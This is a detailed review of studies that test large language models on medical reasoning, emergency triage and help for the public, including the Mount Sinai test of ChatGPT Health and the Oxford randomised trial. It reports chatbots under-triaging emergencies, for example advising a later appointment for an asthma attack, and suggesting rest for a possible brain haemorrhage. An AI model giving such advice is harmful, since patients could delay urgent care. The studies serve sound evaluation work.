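Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, also report a pronounced gap between exam results and accuracy on MR-Bench, a test they built from hospital data. As with BRIDGE, the gap may reflect the change of task as well as the move from tidy to real data.

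### Scoring free-text answers with doctors' criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, avoids the problem of word overlap. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model under test writes a reply to the last message in each. Doctors wrote criteria for each conversation that a reply should or should not meet, each with a point value. A second language model checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned, minus any deductions, divided by the maximum possible.

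Suppose that a user writes that she has had a sharp pain in her chest since lifting a suitcase, and asks whether she should take ibuprofen. Invented criteria for this message might be:

- advises her to get medical help urgently: +10
- asks about breathlessness or a swollen leg: +6
- uses words that a layperson understands: +4
- tells her that it is only a strained muscle: −8

The maximum score is 20 points. A plain reply that sends her to hospital without asking anything scores 14 points, or 70%. A plain reply that asks the right questions but assures her she has strained a muscle scores 6 + 4 − 8 = 2 points, or 10%. Models can use any wording, and dangerous advice lowers the score more than an awkward phrase does.

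The method depends on the criteria, and Ren and colleagues warn that results can vary with the model that applies them. For *CardioBench*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) built 2,263 items from cardiology records and exam data at a Shanghai hospital, and scored most answers both for coverage of required points and for overall clinical quality. The two scores differed by 52.7 points on communication with patients. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 62.6 over all tasks, but weighting the two scores differently could have changed that figure considerably.

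CardioBench's lowest scores include an average of 17.3 for reading heart tracings (ECGs) from images, which fits earlier evidence that general-purpose models are weak at this. Models also averaged 17.3% on five-option multiple-choice ethics questions, where random guessing would give 20%. Models that can follow complex cases would be expected to beat chance here, so the questions, answer key or scoring may be partly at fault.

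### General chatbots against tools sold to doctors

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, 2026) compared general models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. The first version, submitted to *Nature Medicine*, used 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench prompts. General models did better on both, but the journal's reviewers raised serious objections that led to changes in the study.

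One reviewer objected that OpenAI had made the benchmark (HealthBench), the only judge (GPT-4.1) and one of the top performers (GPT-5). Models from the same company may share a style that such a judge scores higher. The reviewer also objected that the researchers had queried the general models through a programming interface but had typed questions into the clinical products' websites, where hidden instructions and length limits may affect the replies. A test with one question and one free-text reply may not suit the clinical products, which look up references for doctors.

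Vishwanath's team responded by adding a test of 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, had asked an internal GPT chatbot during their work. The team also moved to newer general models and added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, as a baseline. Twelve US clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians scored each answer, so 100 questions and six systems produced 1,800 sets of ratings.

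| System | Average rating (1–4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the two clinical products. They agreed much less when rating individual answers, scoring only 0.10 to 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, although when their ratings differed, it was usually by one point. The ranking is therefore more reliable than any individual rating.

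The general models' advantage seems to be more in clarity and completeness than in safety. OpenEvidence's lowest score was 2.84, for clarity. The systems did not differ significantly in how often raters flagged harmful content or invented facts, but 100 questions are too few to rule out differences in rare, serious errors. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the questions, which is inconvenient for a busy doctor but safer than giving a wrong answer.

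To address the objection about the judge, the team replaced GPT-4.1 with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewer pointed out that these were the models under test, and the team agreed to the reviewer's request to treat the clinicians' ratings as the main evidence. The team could not remove the difference in access, because the clinical products offered no programming interface. It also refused to equalise the length and format of answers, arguing that doctors have to read whatever layout a product gives them.

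The objection to single questions still largely applies, because the new test also rates one reply to each question, whereas a doctor using a reference tool can ask a follow-up or open the sources. The questions may also favour general models, because they came from clinicians who had chosen to ask a general chatbot. Doctors may take other questions, such as ones about recent trials, to a specialised product. Another reviewer cited the safety benchmark NOHARM, on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one.

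### Real emergency cases where models beat doctors

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading of real-data tests. It studied OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and appeared as a preprint before *Science* published it in April 2026. The study included difficult teaching cases and 76 real patients from the emergency department of one US academic hospital. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, one of the independent researchers quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, notes that o1 identified the correct diagnosis at triage in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending (senior) physicians.

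The test covered 76 patients, so o1's lead over the better doctor amounts to about nine cases. But o1 dates from 2024, and newer models would probably do at least as well on the same task. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon at the University of Edinburgh, says that such systems "are starting to look like useful second-opinion tools".

The commentators disagree more about how the result was described than about the result itself. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the press release too optimistic for saying that the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". Both o1 and the doctors had listed possible diagnoses from written notes, without having to examine a patient, decide what to do first or take responsibility for the outcome. Xing also criticised the lack of any analysis of which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among older people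 or those who spoke little English, the average would not show it.

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at the company Atman Labs, add in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* that even the brief triage notes came from clinicians who had already questioned the patient and decided what to write down. They also point out that o1 did not list significantly more "cannot-miss" diagnoses than the physicians. These are dangerous conditions that a doctor must rule out even when they are unlikely, such as a brain haemorrhage in a patient with a headache.

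In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested an agent called MIRA on more than 500 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV. Working in a simulated record system, MIRA questioned a simulated patient, ordered tests, prescribed drugs and arranged admissions, choosing from more than 85,000 options. It matched or outperformed two groups of physicians.

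MIRA's result shows that the best systems can now do well even when they have to gather facts themselves, which the Llama models of 2024 could not. However, the simulated patient was unusually helpful, because a second model answered MIRA's questions from a history doctors had already written. Sivanathan and colleagues note that the researchers excluded cases with incomplete documentation. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, the doctors compared with MIRA worked in the German emergency system, so they may have been at a disadvantage with records from Boston.

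### Whether the models had seen the answers

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so their questions may be in models' training data, a problem known as contamination. The *Nature Medicine* reviewers objected that the first version of the comparison included no check for it. One of them said that a public benchmark partly measures how new a model is, because newer models are more likely to have been trained on its questions. This would favour general models, which developers update often.

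Wu and colleagues checked whether BRIDGE items had leaked into the models' training data. At five points in each item, they gave the model the text up to that point and had it predict the next five tokens (words or parts of words). They counted the item as potentially leaked if at least three of the predictions were exactly right. Most tasks passed. The method detects only word-for-word memory, so a model trained on a paraphrase of the same case would also pass.

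Brodeur and colleagues compared o1's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff. As Carneiro explains, they found no significant difference, which makes contamination unlikely but does not rule it out.

Vishwanath's team relied on the NYU questions, which had never been public. The general models led on these as they had on MedQA and HealthBench, so contamination probably does not explain their lead, though it may still have inflated the MedQA scores. A hospital that wants to know how often a model is right, not just which model is better, therefore has good reason to test it on the hospital's own private questions.

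### What real records cannot supply

Benchmark builders can correct many of the differences between exam questions and practice, for instance by removing facts or adding false ones. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations in which models received histories of varying completeness. With full histories, models recognised that they could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases. With only a fifth of the information, they did so in only 13.8%. On another benchmark that they cite, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the question contained a plausible falsehood. Developers can train against such weaknesses and measure the improvement before any patient is involved.

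Records are harder to correct because they contain only what doctors chose to do and write down. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that discharge summaries may omit distracting observations and diagnoses that the doctors considered and dropped. If a model requests a troponin test that nobody ordered, their software replies that the laboratory cannot perform it. The model gets no result, but it may infer from the reply that the treating doctors did not suspect a heart attack.

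Tests built from hospital records also don't involve anyone using the model's answer. In the Oxford trial, chatbots' exam scores did not predict how well members of the public did with the chatbots' help. Even when researchers study how doctors use a model's advice, the results can be hard to interpret. In one of the o1 paper's experiments on treatment decisions, doctors scored 34% without AI and 41% with GPT-4, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing suspects that the doctors simply deferred to the model, but they may have weighed its advice and found it good. The average scores are consistent with either explanation.

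The comparison also leaves out workflow. A *Nature Medicine* reviewer complained that even the revised version did not measure cost, speed or the quality of citations. A doctor with a patient waiting may prefer a slightly worse answer that arrives sooner and cites a source she can check.

A past record also cannot show what would have happened if the doctors had followed the model's advice. If a model recommends sending home a patient whom the doctors admitted, her record cannot show how she would have fared at home. Reviewers can judge whether the recommendation looks safe, but measuring its effect on patients requires a trial.

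## Testing whether ChatGPT Health recognises emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that answers the public's health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, began to test whether its advice would send people to hospital when they needed to go. They typed their questions into the product's website, as a customer would, so they tested the finished product as well as the model behind it.

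Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care, and many people already use chatbots for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on a newer triage test, cites a survey by the health research organisation KFF. Of the people who had used AI for health information, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more. The two rates need to be read together, because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never under-triage but would fill emergency departments with people who had minor illnesses such as sore throats. Under-triage is usually more dangerous for the patient, while over-triage mostly wastes time and money.

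### How 30 scenarios became 960 answers

For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 scenarios from 21 specialties. Each scenario had two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs, which made 60 vignettes. They then varied four details in each vignette: the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance stood in the way of care. Each detail had two settings, which gave 16 combinations per vignette and 960 versions in total.

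Three physicians, all among the study's authors, independently set the correct urgency, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. They had four levels to choose from:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

For half the vignettes they accepted only one level (clear cases), and for the other half they accepted two neighbouring levels (edge cases).

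The messages read more like a form than like something a worried person would write. They listed symptoms and history under headings and included an instruction to use only the information supplied. ChatGPT Health had to give a short explanation, exactly one letter and a confidence percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

### What the 35%, 48% and 52% mean

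The main results concern the clear cases:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Answers | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The 35% and 48% quoted in summaries are therefore accuracies. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) presents them as error rates, calling the system "most error-prone" in non-urgent (35%) and emergency (48%) scenarios. This mistake slightly understates the error rate for emergencies, which is 52%, but nearly halves the rate for non-urgent cases, which is 65%.

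The errors on non-urgent cases were mild. According to The Medical Republic's *'Dangerous': ChatGPT Health fails to spot half of emergency cases*, most of the 83 over-triaged answers advised a scheduled doctor's visit, and none sent the patient to an emergency department. One scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, accounted for 31 of the 83. Many people would want a doctor to check such bleeding even if guidelines allow them to wait.

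The 52% under-triage rate is based on only 64 of the 960 responses. These covered four vignettes, two versions each of an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32. Healthcare Brew (2026) incorrectly reported that ChatGPT Health didn't tell patients with ketoacidosis to go to hospital, which it did in the other 27 responses.

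The asthma failure looks serious. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of a rescue inhaler had brought only partial relief. In the version with measurements, blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised and peak flow (how fast the patient can breathe out) was well below its usual level. Together, these point to approaching respiratory failure. ChatGPT Health described the carbon dioxide level as an early warning sign, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

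After a journal reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 added answers right, which lowered its overall miss rate from 52% (33 of 64) to 17% (33 of 192). The team ran the added tests on 27 January, possibly on an updated model. A bigger problem is that neither percentage estimates how often users with emergencies get bad advice, which would require a sample of the emergencies people actually bring to the chatbot. The results support only the narrower conclusion that ChatGPT Health recognised dramatic emergencies and usually missed one where the danger lay in how the illness was developing.

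*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates of 2% to 17% and over-triage rates of 8% to 29% for other triage tools. These rates seem to be shares of all assessments, so they probably can't be compared with ChatGPT Health's 52%, which is a share of emergencies only. Across all its clear cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in 9.0% of answers and over-triaged in 24.8%, both within the review's ranges. The case mix differs between studies, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is as safe as the other tools.

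### Whether less information makes the advice worse

Ramaswamy and colleagues' data only partly support their argument that their error rates were probably a lower bound because real users would leave out information. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with laboratory results. When the patient described only symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department all 16 times. Among the non-urgent cases, leaving out the measurements raised over-triage from 34.4% to 95.3%. The chatbot tended to be more cautious when it had less information, which would protect some people with emergencies and inconvenience many others. Asthma was an exception: ChatGPT Health missed 15 of 16 cases without measurements and 13 of 16 with them.

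### A companion who plays down the symptoms

News summaries often quoted an odds ratio of 11.7 for the effect of a friend or relative who made light of the symptoms. The figure applies only to edge cases, and it measures whether the advice changed from the chatbot's baseline answer, in either direction. The advice changed in 32 of 240 answers with the companion's remark and in 8 of 240 without it:

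- odds with the remark: 32 ÷ 208 = 0.154
- odds without the remark: 8 ÷ 232 = 0.034
- odds ratio: about 4.5

The published ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) is higher than the ratio from pooled counts because it comes from a statistical model that compares answers within the same case. Such a model gives a larger ratio when answers change much more easily in some cases than in others. The remark raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%.

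Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Just three of the 480 edge-case answers fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe, so the remark mostly moved the advice between options they had accepted. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be chance. Irrelevant reassurance can influence the chatbot, but the odds ratio overstates the danger.

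The researchers found no significant effect of race or gender, but they could not rule out a sizeable disadvantage for Black patients because so few answers under-triaged the patient.

### Crisis messages that appeared unpredictably

ChatGPT can show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US helpline. In one vignette about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained no test results and in none when it included normal results. After a reviewer asked for more cases, the researchers tested seven scenarios in two versions each. The banner appeared in four of these 14 vignettes, and in 41 of 224 answers.

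Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the banner alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts only weakly support this. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers where the person had a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 where the person had active suicidal thoughts but no method. In each group, one of the three scenarios produced every banner. There is much stronger evidence that the banner is unreliable, which is itself a serious problem in a safeguard. But a missing banner did not usually mean that the chatbot advised waiting. In the clear psychiatric cases, it under-triaged one answer in 64.

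### Objections to the exam format

A journal reviewer said the prompts were unlike what a patient would write, and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. The authors replied that restricting answers to a single letter made scoring reproducible, and listed the format as a limitation. They also accepted that the 960 answers were not 960 independent tests, because most of the variations barely changed the advice.

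OpenAI raised a similar objection after publication. Its spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said the chatbot is meant to ask follow-up questions over several turns. OpenAI also said that only a limited number of people had access to ChatGPT Health while it worked on safety. This seems to conflict with Mount Sinai's statement that about 40 million people used the tool daily, but that figure probably covers everyone who asks ChatGPT about health.

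The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the product does better in conversation. An outside group tried to measure how much the format mattered.

### The March replication

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The one they first posted in March was a partial replication with five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 17 scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. In the exam-style condition, the model received instructions like Mount Sinai's and had to choose a letter. In the natural condition, it received only a patient-style message and answered in its own words. Two language models then judged which level of urgency the answer matched.

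Each model gave 170 answers per condition. Average accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% in the natural format, a gain of 6.4 percentage points before rounding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most (14.7 points), while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse in the natural format (−0.6 points).

The researchers then took the asthma and ketoacidosis cases and changed one instruction at a time, a method called ablation. Telling GPT-5.2 to use only the supplied information, to ask no questions or to keep to 150 words left it at 5 correct answers out of 10. Letting it answer in free text raised this to 10 out of 10. A larger run on the asthma case alone counted how often each model recommended emergency care:

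| Model | Had to choose a letter | Answered in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the five models gave correct advice when they did not have to pick a letter, but appeared to miss the emergency when they did. The exam-style format therefore understated these models' ability, although such tests are often suspected of overstating it.

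The effect also depended on the case. When the team used Mount Sinai's symptom-only asthma vignette with its exact instructions, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care in all 16 variants and Claude Opus 4.6 in 7. On the matching ketoacidosis vignette, Opus chose emergency care in 8 of 8 variants without a reassuring companion but in 1 of 8 with one. So a companion's remark can change some models' answers even in a clear emergency, which Mount Sinai had not seen in ChatGPT Health.

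### The same vignettes in different formats

The March scenarios were not Mount Sinai's, so the group later ran all 60 original vignettes through six models. The results, in the version of the paper posted in October 2026, overturn part of the earlier conclusion:

| Message | Required answer | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai's form | Explanation, letter and confidence | 81.8% | 17% |
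| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free text now did slightly worse than the exam format, and patient-style messages that required a letter answer did best. Removing only the answer instructions from Mount Sinai's form made almost no difference. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew their suggestion that natural messages improve performance. They also changed their title, which had attributed triage failure to format, "not model capability", so that it now reads "not only".

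Under-triage was 50% in free text but only 21% when the model had to answer the same patient-style messages with a letter. All the free-text misses advised care on the same day. Mount Sinai's scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "go to the ER now", so the judges scored these answers as C. In 60% of them, whether to go to hospital depended on something the model had asked the patient to check. Because the test ended after one reply, it could not show what the model would have advised next.

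Some of the misses could still be dangerous. A same-day appointment may come too late for a patient close to respiratory failure, and Mount Sinai's physicians had judged that such a patient needed the emergency department. But the advice to "see someone today, and go to hospital if this reading is low" is much safer than the score of C implies.

Neither experiment shows that ChatGPT Health recognises emergencies reliably. The researchers tested models through a programming interface, not the product itself, which ran on a version of GPT-5 mini according to Mount Sinai's log. GPT-5.2's success is weak evidence of how a smaller model with OpenAI's own settings would perform. The patient-style messages were scripted and complete, and one physician checked the rewrites. Judges that could make mistakes assessed the free-text answers, while a program could read the letter answers directly.

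The 17% also does not directly contradict Mount Sinai's 52%, because the rerun used only the basic variant of each vignette, without a companion or an obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health itself had missed one of those four emergency messages, and four answers are too few for a meaningful comparison.

### Later tests and newer models

The effect of a forced choice varies by model. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a follow-up on the format effect, found that multiple choice lowered the accuracy of a small open model with about 4 billion parameters but raised that of a 12-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's accuracy recovered when the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which answer, so its errors came partly from the letters rather than from a lack of medical knowledge.

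In a larger test of psychiatric triage, chatbots that were forced to choose an urgency level erred mostly on the side of caution. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) gave each chatbot 112 vignettes, each as one message containing all the relevant facts, and required it to choose one of four levels. The chatbots under-triaged emergencies in 23 of 415 answers (5.5%, 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%), and 763 of their 786 errors across all levels were too urgent. They did worst on intermediate cases, where ChatGPT Health had done best, so the pattern of failure at the extremes that Mount Sinai found may not apply to other models or illnesses.

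Their study also shows that the correct answer can be uncertain. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and agreement beyond chance was only 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mount Sinai's three physicians reached 0.90, perhaps because they worked from the same guidelines and could mark a case as having two acceptable answers.

Users could not have relied on the chatbots' stated confidence to spot mistakes. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots expressed high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for vignette difficulty.

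OpenAI has since changed the models behind ChatGPT. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its free default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, now performs about as well as its frontier models on health questions. OpenAI bases this on its own evaluations, which cannot replace retesting the current product on the asthma case. Mount Sinai says its team plans to test updated versions.

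Repeating the test in its original form would still leave out the conversation. *CARE-Bench* points out that a single message cannot show whether a chatbot changes its advice as the patient discloses more. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it scripted answers before scoring its advice. This would test whether a chatbot asks an asthma patient about peak flow, though someone who knows why peak flow matters would still be writing the answers.

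## The Oxford trial of chatbots with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, led from the University of Oxford, of whether a chatbot helps members of the public work out what might be wrong with them and decide where to get care. Participants wrote their own messages to the chatbot, whereas researchers or language models wrote the patients' messages in the triage tests of ChatGPT Health.

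### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. They chose from five levels: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. The illnesses included a common cold, a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider in each case. The researchers merged these lists into an answer key.

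Each scenario described a person's symptoms, daily life and medical history. The scenarios were written to include more detail than the decision required, so participants had to work out which facts mattered.

The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They randomly assigned 340 people to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3 and 314 to Command R+, a model that searches the internet before answering. The other 301 were a control group and could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site, usually the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, until every group had produced 600 responses.

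For each scenario, participants chose a level of care and named all the medical conditions they considered relevant to that choice. The level of care counted as correct only if it matched the doctors' answer exactly. The list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the answer key.

### Results with and without people

The researchers also gave each full scenario directly to the models 60 times. On average, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. The table compares these results with how often each model mentioned a relevant condition when a participant was using it.

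| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chats | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants' own answers were much worse. In each of the three chatbot groups, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

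The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if a third of chatbot users' responses named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would. The control group also named more of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had flagged.

Chatbots made no significant difference to how often participants chose the right level of care. Across all four groups, 43% of responses were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Every group tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors had.

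Chatbot users in the trial were worse at naming conditions than people without a chatbot, but the trial did not find that they chose worse care. It therefore supports the conclusion on Bean and colleagues' website, that people "are better off not using chatbots", only for naming conditions. The choice of care matters more for the patient. Someone with a brain haemorrhage who goes to hospital will get the same scan whether or not they can name the condition.

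Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, says in Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that AI has the medical knowledge but "people struggle to get useful advice from it". That fits the results for identifying conditions better than those for choosing the level of care, where the models were wrong in 44% of cases even when given all the facts. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better at choosing the level of care than the people using it. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, suggests a possible reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. She says models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and have far less exposure to the open-ended decisions that doctors learn to make in practice.

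Participants did not seem to notice that the chatbots weren't helping. People in the GPT-4o group were about as confident in their answers as the control group, and Bean and colleagues found they were more likely to say they would recommend LLMs to friends or family for medical purposes.

### Facts that never reached the chatbot

The researchers read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either in answer to the model's questions or unprompted.

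One participant with the gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour. The participant left out where the pain was and how often it came, details that would have pointed to gallstones, and the model suggested indigestion.

The Star's article attributes about half of the mistakes to user error. The researchers found incomplete openings in 16 of 30 conversations, but this doesn't show that users caused half of the mistakes, because the researchers sampled from all conversations, not just the ones that ended badly, and didn't count the causes of mistakes. The sample is also small, so the true share of incomplete openings could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70%.

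Other research supports the idea that missing facts matter. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that asks patients follow-up questions. In one experiment, researchers removed one type of information at a time from written cases, such as symptoms, laboratory tests or scans, and the model's diagnoses became less accurate.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, a model recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency line, although all the participants were in the UK.

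Two participants with the brain haemorrhage scenario described it to GPT-4o in similar words. One reported a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room. The other also said the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to go to hospital.

Andrew Bean, the lead author, told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences". The word "suddenly" should make a difference, because sudden onset of a headache is a recognised warning sign, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began. But advice to lie down in a dark room was dangerous even without that word, because a stiff neck with sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

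Some participants used the chatbot well. In one conversation about renal colic (pain from a kidney stone), Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

### Correct suggestions that people did not pick out

The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants named one in their final answers. Participants therefore often left out relevant conditions that the models had given them.

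The models named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, Rebecca Payne, a GP and co-author of the trial, writes that participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis. Others may have noticed it but not believed it. One participant held back information to test the model's suggestions against it. Two seemed to treat the chatbot as a person, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident". The trial doesn't show how common each reaction was.

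People outside the trial don't automatically follow chatbots' advice either. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of those 63 said they had followed the advice, a lower rate than for search engines or health websites. Some scepticism was reasonable in the Oxford trial, where about two-thirds of the conditions that chatbots suggested were wrong.

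### Exam questions as predictors

The researchers tested the same models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios, to see whether an exam could have predicted these results. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates. Their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

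Chance accounts for some of the weak relationship. Only 6 questions were about tinnitus and 10 about brain haemorrhage, so one lucky answer could change the score for either condition by at least 10 percentage points.

The comparison is also mostly between illnesses rather than between models. It shows that a model's exam score on gallstones is a poor guide to how its users will handle gallstones. A hospital choosing a chatbot would want to know whether the model with the best overall exam score also gives users the best help, and three models are too few to answer that. The models' results on the scenarios are not encouraging. Command R+ named relevant conditions least often when tested alone but mentioned them most often in conversations with users, although that lead was within the margin of error.

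### Simulated patients as predictors

A simulated patient should be a better predictor than an exam, because it holds a conversation. The researchers repeated the trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. For each of 300 conversations, they gave it a scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult one of the three chatbots before answering the same two questions.

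The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, which was much better than real people on the first task and clearly better on the second. Their answers also varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they got the level of care right either every time or never, whereas real people given the same scenario and chatbot reached different answers.

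The simulation might still have been useful if simulated patients had scored low on the same scenarios as real people. To check this, the researchers fitted a line to the scores for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that where simulated patients scored 10 points higher, real people did too. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the level of care, a weak relationship, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, effectively no relationship. With only ten scenarios per model, the uncertainty is large. The interval for Command R+ on naming conditions runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

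Bean and colleagues tested only one simulator, with a short prompt, but researchers outside medicine have found similar problems with many others. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, so AI agents appeared more successful than they were with real people. Overly cooperative simulated patients would also explain the higher scores in the Oxford simulation, because they would report their symptoms fully and take the chatbot's answer seriously.

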